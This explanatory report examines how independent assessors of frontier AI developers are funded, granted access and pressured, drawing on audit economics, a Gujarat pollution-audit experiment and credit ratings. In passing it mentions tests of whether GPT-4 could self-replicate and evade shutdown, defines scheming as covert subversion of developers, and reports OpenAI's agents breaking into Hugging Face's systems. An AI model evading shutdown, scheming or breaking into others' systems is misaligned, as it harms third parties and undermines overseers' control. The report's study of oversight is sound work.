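# Independent assessment of frontier AI developers: who pays, who grants access and who controls the findings

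## Who assesses AI developers, and which work depends on independence

Independent assessment of AI developers means judging AI companies and their models from outside those companies. It includes testing what models can do, auditing companies' safety practices, publishing grades that compare companies, and critically reviewing the safety policies that companies write for themselves. The few companies that train the most capable models also hold most of the information an outsider would need to judge them, such as unreleased models, training records and incident logs. Assessors therefore often need permission from the company they are judging, and they sometimes take its money.

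The assessor's ties to the company make little difference for the parts of this work that anyone can check, but they matter a great deal where readers have to take the assessor's word.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, whether they train a model from scratch or significantly extend an existing one. An assessor is any person or body outside the developer that judges its models or conduct.

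Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. In practice, most evaluations are tests, in which the evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and scores its responses. An audit is narrower. The auditor checks a company's records, technology and claims against something fixed in advance, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises, and then tells outsiders how far they can rely on the result. A model can do well on every test while the company that runs it ignores its own rules, and only an audit is likely to catch that.

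Many of those rules are in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A scorecard is a published document that grades several developers against the same criteria.

In first-party assessment, the developer tests itself and reports the results, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. In contracted assessment, an outside organisation works under an agreement with the developer, which supplies access and may pay. A fully external assessor has no agreement with the developer and works from public products and documents.

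Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, divide contracted evaluators into those a company invites and those it commissions and pays, and argue that the company controls the terms either way. Evaluators may also be influenced by the hope of being invited to the next test. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation that the evaluators' own association wrote, cannot remove this influence. Fully external assessors avoid both influences, but they see only what the developer chooses to make public.

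### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. TXCPA's *A Refresher on Auditor Independence* (2026), a guide for accountants in Texas, sets out the American profession's definitions. Independence in fact is the auditor's "mental objectivity and impartiality" during the work. Independence in appearance means avoiding situations that a reasonable outsider who knew all the relevant facts would see as a threat to that objectivity. An assessor of an AI developer is independent in fact if the developer did not influence the assessor's judgement, and independent in appearance if such an outsider would believe that the developer did not.

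Independence in fact and independence in appearance can each fail without the other. Suppose an evaluator has never worked for a developer, owns none of its shares and takes none of its money. Her test turns up a worrying result. The developer's engineers tell her that a fault in the test software caused it, and she puts their explanation in her report without checking. An outsider who examined her finances, career and friendships would find nothing wrong, but she was not independent in fact, because the developer made the judgement that mattered.

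The reverse is easier to find. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams and choose which of its staff they speak to. The assessors had not yet reported on this work, so nobody could know whether these terms would change a finding. They may change none. A reasonable reader would still have grounds for doubt, and an assessment that readers doubt does little to settle anything. (The magazine has a conflict of interest too, meaning a stake that could influence a judgement whether or not it does: its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

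Professional rules on independence deal with circumstances because nobody can inspect a state of mind. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international code of ethics for accountants, lists five kinds of threat to independence: self-interest, self-review (auditing work that one's own firm helped to produce), advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Its example of intimidation is a chief executive who threatens to fire the audit firm if it takes extra time over suspicious bank transfers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asks its staff to attest to their independence biweekly, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. People who test AI models have no uniform rules of this kind. Several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026.

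### Which work needs an independent assessor

Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A rule that excluded them all would exclude much of the expertise, so it helps to distinguish work that needs independence from work that only benefits from it.

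An assessment depends on independence when readers cannot repeat it and the developer gains from one result rather than another. If readers can rerun the work, they are likely to discover a slanted choice eventually, whoever paid. A developer that gains nothing either way has no reason to pressure the assessor.

Interpretability methods are techniques for working out what is going on inside a model from its internal numbers. If a developer's researchers publish such a method with code that runs on a model anyone can download, outsiders can test it and report if it does not work. It then hardly matters that the researchers work for the developer, or that the developer may benefit from the credit. Independence matters more when the claim concerns a closed model. If a company announces that its method found no sign of deception in its own unreleased system, outsiders who have the method still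 cannot check the result, because they do not have the system.

The need for independence also depends on who uses the findings. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is one of OpenAI's four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the primary audience for its work on training runs is OpenAI's own researchers. They can check what Goodfire tells them, so they need its work to be competent more than independent. Members of the public who read Goodfire's published findings are less able to check them.

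A dangerous-capability test on an unreleased model fully meets both conditions. Such a test might measure whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Readers cannot access the model, and the evaluator often has good reason to keep the questions private. Releasing the model does not solve the problem, because the public version may have different safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that many evaluations rely on proprietary prompts, particular human experts or undocumented settings, and that small differences in the model version or even the timing of requests can change the outcome. The developer benefits from a finding of low capability, which lets it release the model sooner and with fewer precautions.

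NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, five business days to evaluate its Astra model, and that SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit but then received only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Nobody outside the two organisations could have measured how much the short window limited the evaluation. The public knows about the short window only because SecureBio published a disclosure.

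Grades for developer conduct depend partly on the grader's independence. A developer gains from a good grade, which it can show to customers, recruits and legislators. If the grader used public documents, readers can check whether a company published the report it promised. They cannot look up how many points to deduct for a missing report, or whether a vague commitment deserves a C or a D. If the grader also sent developers a questionnaire, readers may not be able to see the answers. The more a grade relies on judgement, the more the grader's independence matters, and a publisher can reduce that reliance by publishing its criteria, weights and evidence.

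The weak point in this test is the word "cannot", because a method may be public even though almost nobody has the resources to use it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record shows no sign that Kenya ran a model. The paper concludes that taking part in an evaluation is not the same as being able to conduct one, and it includes the ability to run and repeat tests in its definition of independent evaluation. On that view, an assessment is repeatable only if somebody who does not need the developer's goodwill has the computing power, access and staff to repeat it.

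### The main assessors

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that he estimates the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A smaller number do most of the work on unreleased models.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors fund it. It accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

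Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has an agreement with OpenAI under which it will look for gaps in the company's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind AEF-1. SecureBio covers biological risk.

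Several governments run their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release, with the developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI also releases evaluation tools, and an international network of such institutes has drawn up guidance for third-party evaluators.

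Scorecards come mostly from non-profits and universities. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives developers letter grades. SaferAI rates how well developers manage risk. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose.

Commercial firms have begun to assess AI developers. In September 2026 Anthropic took on the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a separate business relationship with it, as an embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises or systems but is employed by another organisation.

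### From the GPT-4 test to embedded evaluators

Outside testing of frontier models first drew wide attention in March 2023, when OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4. OpenAI had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The model was ineffective at this in preliminary trials. However, the testers could not fine-tune it (train it further for the task), and they never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the released version.

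The team that ran the test became METR later that year. Some readers had taken its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits, but METR later publicly rejected the word, describing the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or as research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it. METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies, no one formally expected the results to affect the decision to release, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Testing unreleased models for dangerous capabilities is the sort of work that most needs independence, but METR itself warned others not to rely on this test.

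Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States followed with a counterpart inside its national standards agency. By the end of 2024 both institutes had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Each government renamed its institute in 2025. Meanwhile, academics pressed for the freedom to assess models without a developer's invitation. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop that Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the organisation Humane Intelligence held in October 2024. Rumman Chowdhury, Humane Intelligence's chief executive, complained there that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", and many speakers wanted legal protection for outsiders who probe a company's models.

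In 2025, developers tried several kinds of assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues place METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, although they write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist. In their survey as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and test periods rarely exceeded a few weeks.

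In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, said outside assessment serves to confirm safety claims, add a separate method and supplement the company's expertise. An assessor can supply expertise however many ties it has to the developer, but those ties matter when it confirms a claim for the public.

Events in 2026 shifted the debate to when assessment should happen. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies promised the White House they would engage an external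 auditor or evaluator.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators from organisations that no frontier developer owns, governs or does other significant business with, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also said that embedded evaluation should complement, not replace, wider outside scrutiny, including broader access for independent researchers.

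## Why an assessor chosen and paid by its subject may report less than it finds

The researchers who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions in September 2026 asked evaluators to accept no reward that depends on their findings. A bonus for a clean report would break that rule. A flat fee can break it too, less visibly, if the company that pays it also decides whether to rehire the assessor. Most of the theory about this incentive comes from financial auditing, where companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts.

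### Finding a fault and reporting it

Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, identify two definitions of audit quality as the most cited. One, from 2014, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is hard to use. The other, from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), is the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it.

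An auditor can be scored by multiplying the probability of finding a fault by the probability of reporting it once found. An auditor who finds 90% of faults and reports half of those scores 45%, lower than a less skilled auditor who finds 60% and reports them all.

DeAngelo argued that the prospect of future fees from a client can make an auditor less likely to report a problem it has found. Simunic and Stein (1986) retrace her reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Later audits of a client cost less because the auditor learns the client's books in the first year. Rival firms expect this, so they bid below the cost of the first year's work and plan to recover the loss from later fees. If the client leaves early, the winner doesn't recover all of that loss, so the client has leverage over it.

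Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in this way. Even if they don't, a client has power over any auditor who would be worse off, for whatever reason, without its business.

### A condition for honest reporting

Suppose an assessor has found a fault and is deciding whether to put it in her report. If she reports it, the client may drop her, and she loses whatever its future business would have earned her. If she leaves it out, she keeps the client, but somebody may discover the omission, and she would then pay for it in lost clients, lawsuits or penalties. An assessor who cares only about money will report the fault if

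q × L > s × V

Here q is the probability that somebody exposes the omission, and L is her loss if that happens. s is the probability that an honest report loses her the client, beyond the chance of losing it anyway, and V is the present value of the client's future business, after costs. The condition leaves out conscience, which makes honesty more attractive, so it describes the pressure on an assessor and does not predict what a particular person will do.

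Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, of which $400,000 remains after the costs of the work, and the evaluator expects five more years of contracts. Discounted at 8% a year, the profit from those contracts is worth about $1.6 million today. If a damning report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, reporting honestly costs the evaluator $800,000 on average. Exposure of a suppressed finding would cost it $10 million, but the chance of exposure is only 5%, so suppressing the finding costs $500,000 on average, which is $300,000 less. Reporting honestly would be the better financial choice only if the chance of exposure were above 8%, or if exposure cost more than $16 million.

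Assessors will rarely face so stark a choice. More often, they may have to choose between a blunt sentence and a softer one that is harder to expose as misleading. If the softer wording cuts the chance of losing the client from 50% to 10%, it saves the assessor $640,000 on average, and it costs the assessor nothing if nobody could ever prove that it was misleading.

Now suppose the evaluator is a non-profit that refuses the developer's money but gets early access to its unreleased models. Donors support it largely because of that access, and without it the evaluator would lose grants worth $1.2 million in today's money over the same five years. With the other numbers unchanged, honesty costs $600,000 on average and silence still costs $500,000. Refusing the fee has cut the gain from silence from $300,000 to $100,000. It can even make honesty the cheaper choice, as it would if access were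 worth only $900,000. But V stays above zero because access also has value.

Access may matter even more to assessors who believe their tests prevent disasters. They can tell themselves that softening one paragraph preserves their chance to catch something worse next year.

Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure but do not quantify it. They add that bad press after a published safety incident gives assessors another reason to soften their conclusions. They present this as a risk and cite no case of an assessor giving way to it.

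### The five threats to independence

The condition assumes an assessor who knows what she is leaving out. The accounting profession's list of five threats also covers assessors who slant a report unintentionally. Under IFAC's guide, accountants first identify any of these threats and then judge whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the remaining threat acceptable.

Self-interest is the threat that most closely fits an assessor chosen and paid by its subject. aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a set of study notes for accountancy students, defines it as the threat that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence the accountant's judgement or behaviour. The words "or other" matter for AI evaluators because continued access is an interest even when no money changes hands. In intimidation, the subject makes the assessor think it is more likely to lose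 the client, either by an open threat or by a hint that someone else could do the next test.

The remaining three can arise without any calculation by the assessor. Self-review would arise if an evaluator helped a developer design its biological tests and a year later had to say whether those tests were adequate. Advocacy arises when the assessor promotes a client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. An evaluator that had lobbied for a developer's preferred bill would find it awkward to report that the developer had broken its promises.

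Familiarity from long or close contact makes an assessor too sympathetic or too ready to accept what it hears. An embedded evaluator who spends a year alongside a developer's safety team will come to like some of its members and trust their explanations. That can lower both of DeAngelo's probabilities, because an evaluator who trusts an explanation stops looking for problems.

The accountants' code (IESBA, 2025) has one set of independence standards for audits and reviews of accounts and another for other assurance work. An accounting firm that vouched for a developer's safety claims would presumably fall under the second set. Most AI evaluators are not accountants, so neither set applies to them.

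### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that how a subject hires its assessor affects what the assessor reports comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a certified private firm to do it.

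The rules let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years running, and they let the regulator strike off a firm that filed false readings and void its other reports. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. In the condition, L was therefore large and q was close to zero.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. That is well below the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors presumably did not take them. An auditor who has agreed the result in advance has no reason to look for faults.

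The researchers took all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small margin. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
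- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also did rechecks at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

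The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. For suspended particles, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system emitted on average 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than plants in the comparison group. Several very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had reasons to think the readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

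Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from better auditors signing up for it. Extra money alone does not explain it either, because a richer firm could have done better work everywhere. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, however, the bias shrank when the incentives changed, so it was not fixed there.

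The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the result, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each one separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail if introduced alone.

| Change | Term of the condition it affects | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowers s, because the plant cannot dismiss an auditor who reports high readings | An unregulated price may not cover the cost of a real audit |
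| Flat fee from a central pool | Breaks the link between the report and the payment | Plants that choose their auditor can still shop for a lenient one, or pay on the side |
| Rechecks | Raise q | Lenient auditors still attract clients, so leniency still pays |
| Accuracy bonus | Adds a direct reward for honesty | Without rechecks there is nothing to base it on |

Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison bears on individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at the plants under that system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, and did not jump at the other plants. This is consistent with the bonuses having an effect. But the researchers also reallocated auditors to plants at the start of that year, and they have to assume that nothing else changed then.

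The evidence on rechecks is more tentative. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been rechecked, presumably because they now thought another recheck was possible.

Two facts limit how far the Gujarat results apply to other fields. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment does not show who would pay for such a system permanently. The regulator also punished plants, cutting off power or water to about 10% of them in the year before the study, so an honest report had consequences.

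### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit ratings offer a test of this in a much richer industry. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors once paid the agencies for their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978.

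While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or stood to gain more from a better grade. This last result is the most persuasive, because a general relaxation of S&P's standards would have raised the ratings of other bonds too. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the rise either, because the rise is measured against Moody's ratings.

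The effect is small, a fifth of a step on the scale, and later work does not show that investor-paid ratings are always better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that charge issuers, including S&P and Fitch, with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. The differences between agencies seem to be at least as large as the difference between payment models.

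*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings can lean towards what the paying investors want, although scrutiny from the rated company's other investors can counteract this. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias. An AI evaluator whose donors already worry about AI has an incentive to please them by reporting alarming findings.

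Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers for AI audits, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, because insurers need accurate estimates of risk. But they don't recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

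DeAngelo argued that paid auditors still have a reason to be honest, because an auditor that deceives to please one client may lose its others if the deception comes out. Simunic and Stein report that she called the value of those other clients a "collateral bond" against cheating. A large firm has a larger bond, so she expected large firms to be more independent. In the condition, L grows with the size of the firm, while V is still the value of one client.

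Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether fees corrupt auditors at the five largest accounting firms in the United States. No client accounted for as much as 0.2% of its firm's business, measured by the sales of the companies the firm audited. But local offices sign the audit reports, and the average client accounted for about 8% of its office's business. If fees corrupt auditors, offices should be more lenient with the clients that matter most to them. Reynolds and Francis checked which of 2,439 companies in financial difficulty received a formal warning that they might not survive the year.

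Reynolds and Francis found that an audit office was more likely to give the warning to companies that were large relative to its other clients. In a wider sample, auditors also gave large clients less freedom over accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to flatter profits. The researchers concluded that auditors are stricter with clients whose failure would hurt the auditors most.

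This is the best evidence for the reputation argument in auditing, but the study assumes that auditors report honestly on smaller clients, so it could not detect a firm that was lenient to everyone. It also cannot separate fear for reputation from fear of lawsuits, which are larger when a large client fails. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms. He sent the paper to the SEC, the American securities regulator, to dispute part of the case for a rule that would have stopped auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit.

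Penalties are also less certain than the argument requires. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases (17%) in which misstated accounts had come to light, and that it was less likely to charge the largest firms. They point out that auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case, so nobody can say whether 17% is too low. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms, had a great deal to lose but still approved the accounts of its client Enron, and it collapsed after the fraud there emerged in 2001.

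The kind of reputation that helps an auditor also depends on what the buyers want. Investors who buy shares want honest accounts, which gives a company some reason to hire a strict auditor. In Gujarat the plants were the only buyers, and an auditor gained more by being known as lenient.

### Few clients, few assessors and no agreed limit

AI evaluators are in some ways closer to Gujarat's auditors than to the large accounting firms. The collateral bond depends on having many clients, and only a handful of frontier developers invite outside evaluators in. An evaluator that works with four of them depends on each for a quarter of its access on average, about three times the share that Reynolds and Francis found for a client of a local audit office. If it is lenient with one developer, the other three may not punish it. Donors, governments and other researchers would, but only if they found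 out.

Assessors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. A developer that dislikes its evaluator may struggle to find a credible replacement, but most of this testing is voluntary, so the developer can do without one. Scarcity also lowers q, because the few people most able to recheck a test are busy with their own. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries partly relieve these pressures with compulsory audits, standard contracts and a regulator.

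The largest difference is probably that AI evaluation has no agreed standard. The Gujarat rechecks worked because the law set a limit for suspended particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two people with the same equipment could measure against it. AI evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often do not state what would make a model pass or fail. If an evaluator writes "limited uplift" where a stricter one would have written "significant uplift", nobody can show that the judgement is false. Developers also update models during a test, so a second team that arrived ten days later might be testing a different model.

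## Who pays the evaluators: developers, donors and customers

Outsiders can seldom prove that an evaluator's judgement is wrong, so they ask who paid for it. Some evaluators rely on donations and refuse developers' money. Others charge no fee but run their tests on computers the developer pays for, and a growing number are businesses that sell their work. Evaluators have no agreed rule for choosing among these arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic conceded that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" (CNBC, 2026).

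### METR and the donor-funded model

METR takes no payment for assessing risk, including for its tests of new models, its reviews of developers' risk reports and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It does accept free access, including tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill model use, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others. METR puts no dollar value on these tokens, so outsiders cannot compare them with the donations it receives.

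METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In an earlier, undated appeal for funds, METR said it was open to gifts from such employees if it excluded senior decision-makers and kept the gifts below half of its funding. It listed this among its own conflicting incentives. Under that rule, METR could have received, for example, 40% of its income from people who worked for the companies it tested.

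The donors METR names include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, along with individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. AISI also gives it money. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

METR received $13,603,035 in contributions in 2024, which was 99.7% of its revenue, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which republishes figures from its tax return. The rest was investment income, and METR earned nothing from selling services. It spent $8,234,524, leaving a surplus of $5.4 million that would have lasted about eight months at the same rate of spending. Its net assets at the end of the year equalled this surplus, so it had begun the year with no reserves.

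In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, which CNBC presented as a rise from the 2024 figure. Fundraising has clearly grown, but the 2024 figure in the filing covers contributions that METR counted as income in that calendar year, whereas donors may pay commitments over several years or make them conditional. The comparison therefore doesn't show that METR's yearly income has grown fivefold.

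METR's earlier funding request is a better comparison. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or $15 million in all. The new commitments would cover that amount for more than four years. So far METR is the only source for the $71 million figure, because its 2026 tax return cannot appear before 2027.

Lack of money may no longer be holding METR back. In the undated appeal, it said that fundraising limited its recruiting because AI companies' pay was soaring. In 2024, none of the key staff listed in its tax return earned more than $275,000, including pay from related organisations. By September 2026, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was telling Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit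 evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Donations also don't remove METR's need for access. METR lists 22 risk assessments up to September 2026, and 19 of them were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

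### Transluce: no fee, but the developer's computers

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI starts in early December 2026 and lasts six weeks. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace.

This arrangement has a practical justification. Thorough testing requires running a model many times, and an unreleased model usually runs only on machines the developer controls. If OpenAI billed Transluce for that, donors' money would go to the company being assessed. The bill could also be large for a small non-profit. Transluce said in an appeal for donations that it planned to increase its computing budget tenfold.

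Free computing is a weaker inducement than a fee because Transluce cannot save it or spend it on salaries. It can still affect the work, since an evaluator that uses the developer's machines may have to ask before repeating an expensive test. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details. That prospect probably gives Transluce more reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI than six weeks of free computing does.

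In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some, including METR and Transluce, decline on principle. OpenAI also said that payment never depends on the results, but it still decides which assessors to invite back.

### Evaluators that are businesses

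Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is a clear example of an evaluator paid by the developer it assesses. Its staff will work inside Anthropic, testing the company's safeguards and assessing whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly, citing its "importance and urgency", but according to CNBC it also said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

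Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, which reviewed the assessment before Irregular published it. Investors put $80 million into Irregular in 2025. Vals AI, another for-profit, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Its *About Vals* describes benchmarks that measure whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors.

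An evaluator that sells to buyers of AI has a stronger incentive to be accurate than one that sells to developers, as long as developers are not also its customers. A law firm choosing between two models wants an accurate ranking. It will pay to learn whether a model drafts sound contracts, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help somebody build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

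Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that its role "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which fits ITPro's report on its main audience. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value its independence, but OpenAI may try again, and a sale at that price would be worth far more to them than any fee. Goodfire also has a financial tie to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which was among the investors when it raised $50 million in April 2025.

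### Apollo Research: from grants to investors

Apollo Research started with donated money. On the recommendation of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the foundation Good Ventures gave it one grant of $1,535,480 (Good Ventures, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023) and another of $2,178,700 (Good Ventures, *Apollo Research — General Support*, 2024).

In January 2026 Apollo left the charity that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It said market demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard for a non-profit to meet at scale. Apollo Research (2026) named the investors in its first funding round, led by the firm 50Y, but did not disclose the amount. Philanthropy still pays for some of its governance work and research.

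To limit pressure from investors, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats, and a second once the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first. The seats offer less protection against pressure from customers. Apollo now builds software that monitors AI agents and offers it first to companies at the frontier of developing or using them. If a developer that Apollo assesses also bought the software, Apollo would have a reason to keep that developer happy even if it charged nothing for the assessment.

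According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo for this pilot, though Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise to provide the tools and computing. OpenAI's policy of offering payment to all assessors suggests that a fee was available, and Apollo's reasons for becoming a company suggest that it has no objection in principle to being paid, but neither point shows whether it is being paid for this work.

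### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

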